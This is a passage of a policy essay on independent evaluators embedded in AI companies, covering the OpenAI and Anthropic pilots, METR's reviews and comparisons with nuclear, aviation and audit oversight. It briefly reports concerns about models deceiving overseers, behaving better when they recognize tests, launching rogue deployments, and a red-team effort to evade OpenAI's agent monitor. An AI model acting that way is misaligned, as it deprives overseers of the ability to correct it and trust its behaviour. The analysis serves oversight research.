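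| Publication | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redactions to protect critical interests | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive a harsh report | Not among the terms Transluce lists |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models weakens the case for embedding evaluators. Apollo and others want evaluators inside AI companies because a model can be dangerous before release, but Transluce can publish results only on models that OpenAI has already released. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceives its overseers far more often than earlier models did, it could report this to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings, but not to the public. A ban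 that ended after a few months, or when staff began to rely on the model, would protect most of the same secrets.

In other respects the terms are much better than a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which required testers to get its written approval before publishing research. One excerpt classed the agreement's terms as confidential, so a tester bound by it could not freely tell readers about the limits on its work. Transluce will now report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo, which has a similar right, calls this "meta-transparency". Readers will at least be able to see where an assessment has gaps, though not what the evaluators would have found with fuller access.

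OpenAI has the power to approve Transluce's evaluators and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could also use such a screen to keep out someone known for harsh reports. A simple safeguard would be for the evaluator to publish how many people the company had turned down and on which grounds, without naming them.

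Embedding evaluators in a company also makes job offers more likely. After four months, the company knows which evaluators it would like to hire, and they have seen how interesting the work is. A cooling-off period lasting until a year after their final report would reduce the temptation, but some evaluators would miss out on a good job, so their own employer should warn them of this before they volunteer.

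The fear of not being invited back applies to these pilots too. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore write its first report while still negotiating access for the second assessment. The pressure would be lower if OpenAI had committed to the second assessment before the first began.

Goodfire's pilot looks least like a validation. It will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may make the models safer, but someone else should judge whether the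 improvements worked.

### The dispute over employee-level access

The pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and it has no obvious reason to understate it. Apollo had also said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he too thinks the pledge is unmet. He points out that OpenAI did not mention what Altman had said in September and instead presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement among AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

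In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the depth of access the company gives assessors. She said they were getting some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to "key, relevant and timely safety claims". OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

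This argument has some merit, because a company that had never hosted outsiders would be reckless to open every system to four organizations on the same day, especially when some of the information would be valuable to thieves. The term "employee-like" is also vague, since a new engineer and the head of research can see very different things. The Forum's version is more useful. It says evaluators should get what the company's own senior staff would have if they were doing the same risk assessment.

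The pilots also fail this more precise test. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An OpenAI researcher studying the same question could presumably message a colleague in another team without asking permission.

Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their own blind spots, and that a list of pre-approved names can prevent this. Suppose 500 people at a company work on its models, five of them know about a certain problem, and the company approves 20 people to talk to evaluators. If it drew the names at random, the chance that the list included at least one of the five would be less than 20%. The chance could be much higher if the company chose the most relevant staff, or lower if it had something to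 hide. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others, but they need to know whom to ask for.

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Some check of this kind is sensible, because an engineer speaking informally may be out of date or wrong. But OpenAI should have to give a reason for each refusal, since readers should react very differently if a statement is false than if it is embarrassing.

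The argument became sharper in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during the talks.

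Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access on offer "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". The memo is less independent than it may seem, because Von Arx, the most prominent critic in November, founded Nightingale. But if Meinke's description is right, the memo's conclusion follows. One of the claims is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Six people can't establish that from records of part of one model's training, however long they study them.

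Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about what OpenAI intended. Chen spoke of "initial" access, so more may follow. Under the November announcement, Apollo was to get "selected" models and "relevant" training data in the first stage, and both words left OpenAI a lot of discretion. An evaluator in Apollo's position should insist on an appendix that lists the models, stages of training and types of records, and the date by which each will be available.

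Evaluators could also agree to announce a pilot only once their accounts work and they have opened the promised records. The company gets most of the good publicity on the day it presents its new assessors, before they have most of their access, so delaying the announcement would give it a reason to provide that access quickly.

### What Anthropic has promised

On October 15, Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had worked with Anthropic on several reviews of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. The company explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and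 then share evidence and their conclusions about the risks.

A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, whether this approach would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. But an evaluator who understands a danger as well as the staff do could still have no influence over what the company does next. Evaluators who can only write about the danger have the expertise for effective challenge but not the standing. Apollo similarly warned in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions.

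Anthropic can presumably also end or change the arrangement, since it chose METR and decided what "employee-like" would include. The promise still has value, because METR has criticized Anthropic before and kept working with it, which is better evidence of good faith than an announcement. But oversight that depends on good faith is likely to be weakest when a finding would delay an important model.

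On paper, Anthropic's promise is broader than OpenAI's, though OpenAI has published more detail about its own. Evaluators would benefit from asking for a commitment as broad as Anthropic's, with terms as specific as those in Transluce's announcement.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had violated its "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure.

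OpenAI did not name the organization. Korbak says he was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. That role makes METR an obvious guess, but it does not show that METR received the information or that the information concerned the attack.

The researchers later published a joint open letter about the company. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered the letter in *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026). According to the report, OpenAI complained that they had gone outside its established procedures. Talking to outside investigators had been part of the job for at least one of them, so the dispute may partly concern the limits of that job.

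Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of letting companies do that. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he knows how such cases can go but is also more likely to side with the researchers. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, declined to take a firm view until more facts were known. He explained that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern within the company, but not those who go to a private organization or the press. He thought it probably should not protect those disclosures.

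Bullock's caution seems right. If the researchers sent out a plan of OpenAI's infrastructure that nobody needed for a safety assessment, most employers would have fired them. If they gave METR information it needed to understand a serious incident, dismissal looks much harder to defend. The public record doesn't show which account is closer to the truth.

Even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious. Suppose an engineer thinks a frank talk with an evaluator carries a 2% risk of losing her job, along with shares and future pay worth $3 million. The talk has an expected cost to her of $60,000 and no personal benefit. If she is unsure what the rules allow, staying silent is safer for her, even if she doesn't think her employer is vindictive.

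Embedded evaluation should reduce this problem in one respect, because it gives staff an approved way to talk to outsiders. But if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer worried about her managers is unlikely to use that route, so the evaluators may hear mainly from staff with little to report.

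A clearer rule would separate talking from taking documents. Staff could privately discuss anything relevant to the assessment with embedded evaluators, and the company would promise in writing not to punish them for it. Copying files to an outside account would still break the rules. These talks carry a much smaller risk of leaks than conversations with outsiders, because the evaluators work on site and are already bound by confidentiality. The company should send the promise to every employee before the evaluators arrive, because a clause in a contract that staff never see won't reassure them.

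### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees nuclear power plants in the United States, has stationed resident inspectors inside them since the late 1970s. It expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The inspectors work at the plant day to day, but the NRC employs them and decides where to send them. Although fees from the companies it regulates cover most of the NRC's budget, a company cannot pick its inspector or withhold its fees after a bad report.

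Federal rules require a nuclear plant to give NRC inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular plant employees get. This is close to what Altman promised, except that a plant's managers can't narrow it later. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Federal law also forbids employers to punish workers for taking safety concerns to the NRC. An OpenAI engineer who speaks to Apollo has no comparable protection, because Apollo is a private organization.

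The NRC has traditionally limited an inspector to about seven years at one plant. People who share a workplace and a small town for a decade tend to become friends, and an inspector may start to see a familiar fault as normal. The limit is fairly long because an inspector needs time to learn a complicated plant, and the NRC loses some of that knowledge with each move.

Inspectors on site can still miss a great deal. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel over a period of years, while resident inspectors worked at the plant. When workers discovered the hole in 2002, less than half an inch of metal was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The operator later agreed to pay $28 million after prosecutors accused its employees of misleading the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the plant's condition.

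Evaluators inside AI companies have a harder job than inspectors at nuclear plants. The NRC has detailed standards for pumps, valves and welds, while experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. AI companies also compete with each other and want to protect their secrets, so they worry more about an evaluator who moves from one company to the next than power plants do about an inspector who moves between them.

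Rotation would also need a different schedule, and postings of one or two years seem more suitable. An AI company's methods and staff can change completely within seven years, but an evaluator who leaves after six weeks or four months may only just have learned which questions to ask. Staggered start dates would let each newcomer overlap with someone who already knows the company. The NRC often posts more than one inspector to a site, which makes such handovers easier.

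## Reporting the findings and getting them acted on

Most people who rely on an evaluator's findings haven't seen what she saw inside the company and can't question its staff or rerun her tests, so her report has to show them how far to trust it. It also has to reach someone who can get a fault fixed or a release delayed. METR's reviews of Anthropic, published between October 2025 and November 2026, are an unusually well-documented attempt to do this at a frontier AI company. The record of Boeing's in-house safety reviewers shows what can go wrong when people with official authority to object have little standing with their managers.

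### What readers need to know

A useful report begins with the exact claim that the validator tested. "The company would probably notice if the model sabotaged its research" is a better claim than "The model is safe" because it is specific enough for readers to ask what evidence would show whether it is true.

Readers also need to know which models, records and staff the validator had access to, for how long, and what she planned to check but didn't. If the company used a right to redact non-public information from the published version, she should describe the kind of information removed and the company's reason for removing it. She should also say whether she would still reach her conclusion without that information.

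The report should also disclose disagreements within the team, including how many people dissented and in which direction. If three of five evaluators think a risk is low and two think it is high, "we consider the risk low" accurately reports the majority view but hides that one change of mind would have reversed it.

The validator should judge separately whether the company's claim is true and whether the company's evidence supports it. An argument that reaches the right conclusion about this year's model by luck may fail for next year's.

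### METR's reviews up to May 2026

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In a 2025 pilot, it asked METR to review its report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later disaster. Anthropic had concluded that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

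METR says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it read Anthropic's report with and without redactions, along with a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to depend on. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

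METR assessed the redactions by asking:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether Anthropic's public reasons for removing it were good ones
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with Anthropic

The redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. METR thought they were justified, but it asked Anthropic to summarize some missing information about how the models differed in capability, and Anthropic did so. Any developer could copy these tests and mark its redactions the same way with almost no effort.

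METR also graded its objections. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one made a particular claim less certain, and a critical one would probably have changed the conclusion. The final review had nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might reason in harmful ways without writing any of it down, in which case Anthropic's tests could miss it. METR still agreed that the risk was low.

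An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and METR reports that Anthropic addressed many of them. This is some evidence of effective challenge. But someone who reads only the final review can't tell which faults Anthropic fixed and which objections METR dropped after hearing Anthropic's side.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the original and the revision, and told readers to rely on the first review. METR worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognized Anthropic's tests, and it knew of some mild misbehavior that those tests had missed. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that nobody had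 when deciding whether to release it.

METR did the same in May with the review that found Anthropic had given too little support for its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research.

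METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all these reviews. Either the risks were low or METR was too lenient, and the absence of a catastrophe barely helps us tell which, since even a model with a 5% chance of causing one usually wouldn't. METR's specific objections are better evidence of its independence than its verdicts are, because a captured reviewer would have had little reason to look for a miscounted survey answer.

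### The reports of November 5

METR's largest study of Anthropic concerned how much faster the company was improving its models. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than regulators or the company's own safety staff expect.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study, which ran from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

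| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About 2 times as fast; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| How much faster are scores rising on Anthropic's combined benchmark index? | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| What if METR makes other reasonable choices in the analysis? | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
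| What if it includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the current acceleration comes from AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% |

The range in the third row is the most useful for readers because the confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. At 1.1 times, almost nothing would have changed. METR therefore also relied on other evidence, much of it secret.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was also not unanimous. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Researchers who set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

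Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

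METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The check was of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR reported that the team member who had discussed a job at Anthropic had received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work.

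On the same day, METR published its review of what Anthropic had told the public in its August risk report about how much AI sped up its research. The company had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic had added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

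Anthropic's public wording matched its best guess, so it was not false, but it left out the company's doubts about AI-accelerated progress. Those doubts mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have caught the omission, which is a strong argument for asking evaluators to compare a company's public statements with its private ones.

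### What Anthropic did next

On November 10, five days after METR's two reports, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The declaration appeared in an amended version of the filing that American companies make before selling shares to the public. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. It said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not concede that the July models had met the threshold.

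METR's criticism may have hastened the declaration, but the timing doesn't prove it. Anthropic had the internal data long before November, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to tell investors about important risks. In September, while METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for slower frontier development. Dated drafts of the filing, or minutes of the meeting where Anthropic made the decision, would be much better evidence of what led to the declaration.

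Anthropic has accepted METR's findings more readily than requests for the evidence behind them. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked the company for the full report on November 27. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on December 4 that it broadly agreed with METR but would not supply the redacted material. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Later that day, Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

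Byrne's request is reasonable, because Anthropic's argument is about competitors and doesn't rule out a committee reading the report in private. But a committee can leak, and its members may not know how to interpret a chart of training efficiency. Anthropic could instead let a few specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute read the full version and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from it. The institute already tests Anthropic's models before release, so it has experience keeping the company's secrets.

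### Conclusions that rest on hidden evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor publishes a conclusion based on private facts without disclosing them. He does not mean the term as an insult, since the practice lets the public learn something about a company that would otherwise disclose nothing. But readers have to trust the assessor's judgment as well as her honesty.

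Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for companies to make standard claims that an outsider can confirm. An accountant can certify that a company has $3 million in the bank without publishing the company's bank statements, because everybody agrees on how to count money. Experts have no agreed way to convert test scores into a probability of losing control, and they can't develop one if they never see the evidence behind one another's conclusions.

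Cotra's argument seems right for evidence about methods but weaker for details such as the exact design of a training run. An evaluator can also ask readers to take less on trust by giving one estimate based on the public evidence alone and another based on everything she saw. Suppose she thinks a claim is 60% likely on the public evidence and 90% likely overall. The odds rise from 1.5 to 9, so readers can see that the redacted evidence multiplied them by six. A reader who doubts her judgment can stay closer to 60%.

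Assessors face a harder choice when a company refuses to provide any evidence. Shlegeris points out that if an assessor gives her best guess, a company with something bad to hide does better by hiding it. If she assumes the worst, people inside the company will know she is wrong and stop taking her seriously. He recalls that the website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because it had disclosed little, and that some Google DeepMind staff then found the site less credible. If an assessor graded disclosure separately from her estimate of risk, she could penalize secrecy without pretending to know what the company was hiding.

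### One report on four companies

METR worked under different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response.

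METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. None of the companies would have wanted to publish that about itself, so it mattered who had editorial control.

| Publication | Company's control over the wording | Company's control over the evidence |
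|---|---|---|
| METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit METR's draft; METR signed off on the final text | Anthropic could remove evidence while editing |
| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | None over the public report | Each company approved what METR disclosed about it |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | None over the conclusions | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |

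METR (2026) disclosed in its note on the September summary that Anthropic had a chance to edit the text. The terms for controlling the text differed within three months for the same evaluator and company, so readers should look for a note on who controlled it before reading the findings.

The four-company report had serious weaknesses, which METR itself described. Any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main question. It explained that it depends on good relations with the companies.

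Silent exits are the worst of these weaknesses because they can distort a whole industry's record. Suppose ten companies take part, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave before publication. Readers then see problems at one of eight companies (12.5%) instead of three of ten (30%). Requiring the evaluator to name every company that started would fix this without revealing anything else about those that left. Companies might be slower to sign up, but METR is in a better position to insist on this rule after a successful pilot with four of the largest developers.

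### Boeing's delegated reviewers

The people who check Boeing's aircraft have legal authority to withhold approval, which evaluators of AI companies lack. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them. The FAA used to appoint these reviewers individually, but under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company also selected and supervised them.

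In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor had caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once needed more than ten seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". Safety assessments assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no sign that any had told the agency.

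The committee also published the results of an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification. Among the delegated reviewers who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities had also found signs of undue pressure in 2019. It noted that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, while Boeing's delegated organization had around 1,500 people.

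None of this proves that pressure kept those reviewers silent about the simulator test. Some may have thought it was not their job to report it, or assumed that someone else had. An ordinary engineer under no pressure could make the same mistake. But a validator who expects trouble for speaking up has a strong reason to stay silent when in doubt.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the reviewers Boeing selects and assign them safety advisers at the agency. The reviewers may contact the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work face fines. Boeing also moved its reviewers into a more separate chain of command.

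An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that the reorganization had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not eliminated them. The panel was particularly concerned about how Boeing set its reviewers' salaries and ranked them for furloughs. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for alleged violations from September 2023 to February 2024. One allegation was that after a delegated reviewer found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, an employee pressed the reviewer to approve it so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

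The reform did some good, since the FAA learned about that incident and acted on it. But the proposed fine was less than half an hour of Boeing's revenue, so it can't have changed the company's incentives much. The FAA's stronger remedy was to take back the work. After the crashes it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and it let the company resume only part of that work in September 2025. Having to wait for a government inspector before each delivery gives a manufacturer a good reason not to interfere with its own reviewers.

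### Who hears the findings and who can halt a release

METR can publish its opinion of Anthropic, but it can't block a model's release. A delegated reviewer at Boeing can refuse approval, but her pay depends on the company she is checking. Ideally, a validator of frontier AI would work for an outside employer and be able to delay a release. No developer is likely to give an outsider an unlimited veto, so it matters a great deal who hears her findings and what happens next.

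If a validator reports only to the team that built the model, her findings will reach the people who can fix it fastest but who least want a delay. Reporting to the board helps with that reluctance, if its members ask for her findings before the launch date is fixed. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. A board or trust that has to ask for reviews will probably forget in the weeks when they matter most, so the company should send it every review automatically.

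Who has the power to halt a release should depend partly on who would suffer from a mistake. Suppose a halt would cost the company $50 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage if the model has a fault. Halting is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 50/2,000, or 2.5%. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, halting saves it money only if the chance is above 50/200, or 25%. If the chance is between 2.5% and 25%, a company that considers only its own costs will release the model when it should wait.

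Governments could close that gap, though few have tried. In November, a British MP asked about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt advanced AI development, and about what he called Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister's answer, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), addressed neither point.

A company could let a validator impose one delay, perhaps of ten working days, if she finds a critical fault. The chief executive could overrule her, but only with written reasons copied to the board. The burden would be small if validators used this power rarely. Overruling her would also leave a record that investigators could find later, and many executives would rather not create one.

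### Following up

Most findings don't justify stopping anything, and the usual danger is that people agree with them but never make the changes. JPMorgan's reviewers let this happen when they approved a model on condition that the traders replace their spreadsheets, which the traders never did.

A simple register can prevent this. Each finding gets a permanent number, a severity grade, a named person responsible, a deadline, and a description of the evidence that would show it was fixed. The validator should decide when to close a finding, because the developer has an interest in calling it closed. Permanent numbers would also have let readers follow what happened to the 23 issues in the draft of METR's pilot review.

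In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a three-week attempt to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. The attempt exposed a number of new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI may well be right, but an agreement that pays for three weeks of finding weaknesses should also provide a few days, some months later, to check that they have been fixed.

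### When the validator is overruled

A validator who loses an argument inside the company can put her objection in the file, take it to the board, refuse to sign, or tell the public or a regulator. Each step is riskier for her than the one before, so she should know in advance which ones her contract allows. Refusing to sign is useless if readers never learn that she was asked to. If her contract treats the disagreement itself as confidential, she could breach it by going public. Even OpenAI's pilot programs don't allow publication of results on internal-only models.

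Financial auditors have a better arrangement. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the former auditor about accounting or the scope of the audit. The former auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A company can still replace an auditor it dislikes, but these disclosures make the reason hard to hide.

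AI companies could copy this rule now. Whenever an evaluation ended early, or a company released a model over an evaluator's objection, both sides would publish a short statement within a week. The evaluator would not need to reveal secrets, because a competitor would learn nothing useful from "we found a critical problem, and the company disagreed." But that statement would give customers, insurers and regulators a reason to ask the company what the problem was.

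## Checking the validators

A company can rely on a bad validator as well as overrule a good one. A validator who skipped half her tests is unlikely to mention it, and her report may look as thorough as an honest one. Somebody else has to check her work, but hardly anyone in AI has that job yet.

### Four ways to check

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting her files | Whether she did the work she described and had evidence for her conclusion | Tests she never thought of; records she made up |
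| Repeating her work | Whether her measurements hold up | Mistakes that both teams make; judgments that nobody can rerun |
| Testing her on planted faults | What share of known faults she finds | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Holding her liable for harm | Whether a court thinks she was careless | Faults that cause no harm, or harm that nobody can trace |

Inspecting files is cheap, but it favors validators who write a lot down. Checkers who repeat the work are harder to fool, as the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors showed, but repeating it can cost nearly as much as the original, so they usually repeat only a sample. The threat of a lawsuit costs little until something goes wrong and may make a validator more careful, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to help.

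Planted faults have an advantage over the other methods because the checker knows the right answers in advance. The checker can therefore see how much a validator misses, which nobody can learn from the validator's files.

### Estimating what a validator misses

Since the 1970s, some programmers have planted errors in software to estimate how many real ones remain. The same method can also test a validator. Suppose a checker plants 20 faults in a system, such as a test set that overlaps with the training data or a safety filter that fails in one language. The validator doesn't know which faults are planted and, ideally, doesn't know that any are. She finds 8 of the planted faults, along with 12 real ones that the checker didn't know about.

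Her detection rate is 8/20, or 40%. If she finds real faults at the same rate, the system had about

12 / 0.4 = 30

real faults, so she missed about 18. But 20 planted faults are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 19% to 64%, which puts the number of real faults anywhere from 19 to 63. The table shows how planting more faults narrows the range if she still finds 40% of them.

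| Planted faults | Found | 95% interval for the detection rate | Real faults implied by 12 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 19% to 64% | 19 to 63 |
| 50 | 20 | 26% to 55% | 22 to 45 |
| 100 | 40 | 30% to 50% | 24 to 40 |

These ranges account only for chance in how many planted faults she found. The estimate also assumes that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones, and this assumption matters more than the sample size. If she is half as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, her detection rate for real faults is 20% and the system had about 60 of them.

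The checker can make the assumption more plausible by copying faults that caused trouble in other systems. Scoring each kind of fault separately also helps. Suppose 10 of the 20 planted faults were in the documents and 10 were in the model's behavior, and the validator found 8 in the documents and none in the behavior. Her overall score of 40% would be misleading, because she reviews documents well but may be unable to test a model.

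Tests of validators need to include sound systems as well as systems with planted faults, because a validator who reports a serious fault in every system will catch every planted one. If a validator flags 80% of the faulty systems and 60% of the sound ones, a warning from her raises the odds of a fault by only a third.

If validators were tested on planted flaws, they would probably do worse than they expect. In a trial that Schroter and colleagues published in 2008, the *BMJ* sent its reviewers medical papers with nine major errors planted in each. On the first paper, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average, and a short training course barely helped. They were experts reading papers in their own field, which is easier than finding a hidden behavior in a large AI model.

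Airports make such tests part of the daily routine. Many X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, and soon afterward show the screener whether the weapon was real. An AI regulator could slip a few faulty models into a validator's ordinary work. Researchers have already trained dozens of models with hidden behaviors to test auditing tools, but a regulator would have to build new ones and keep them secret, since validators could practice on the public ones. To test how validators check claims about a company's procedures, the regulator could plant faults in copies of old records, which is safer than tampering with live ones.

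### Inspections of financial auditors

The largest system for checking validators oversees the auditors of company accounts. Until 2002, American audit firms mostly reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen's quality controls a clean report around the start of 2002, just after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts Andersen had approved. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the files of firms that audit listed companies.

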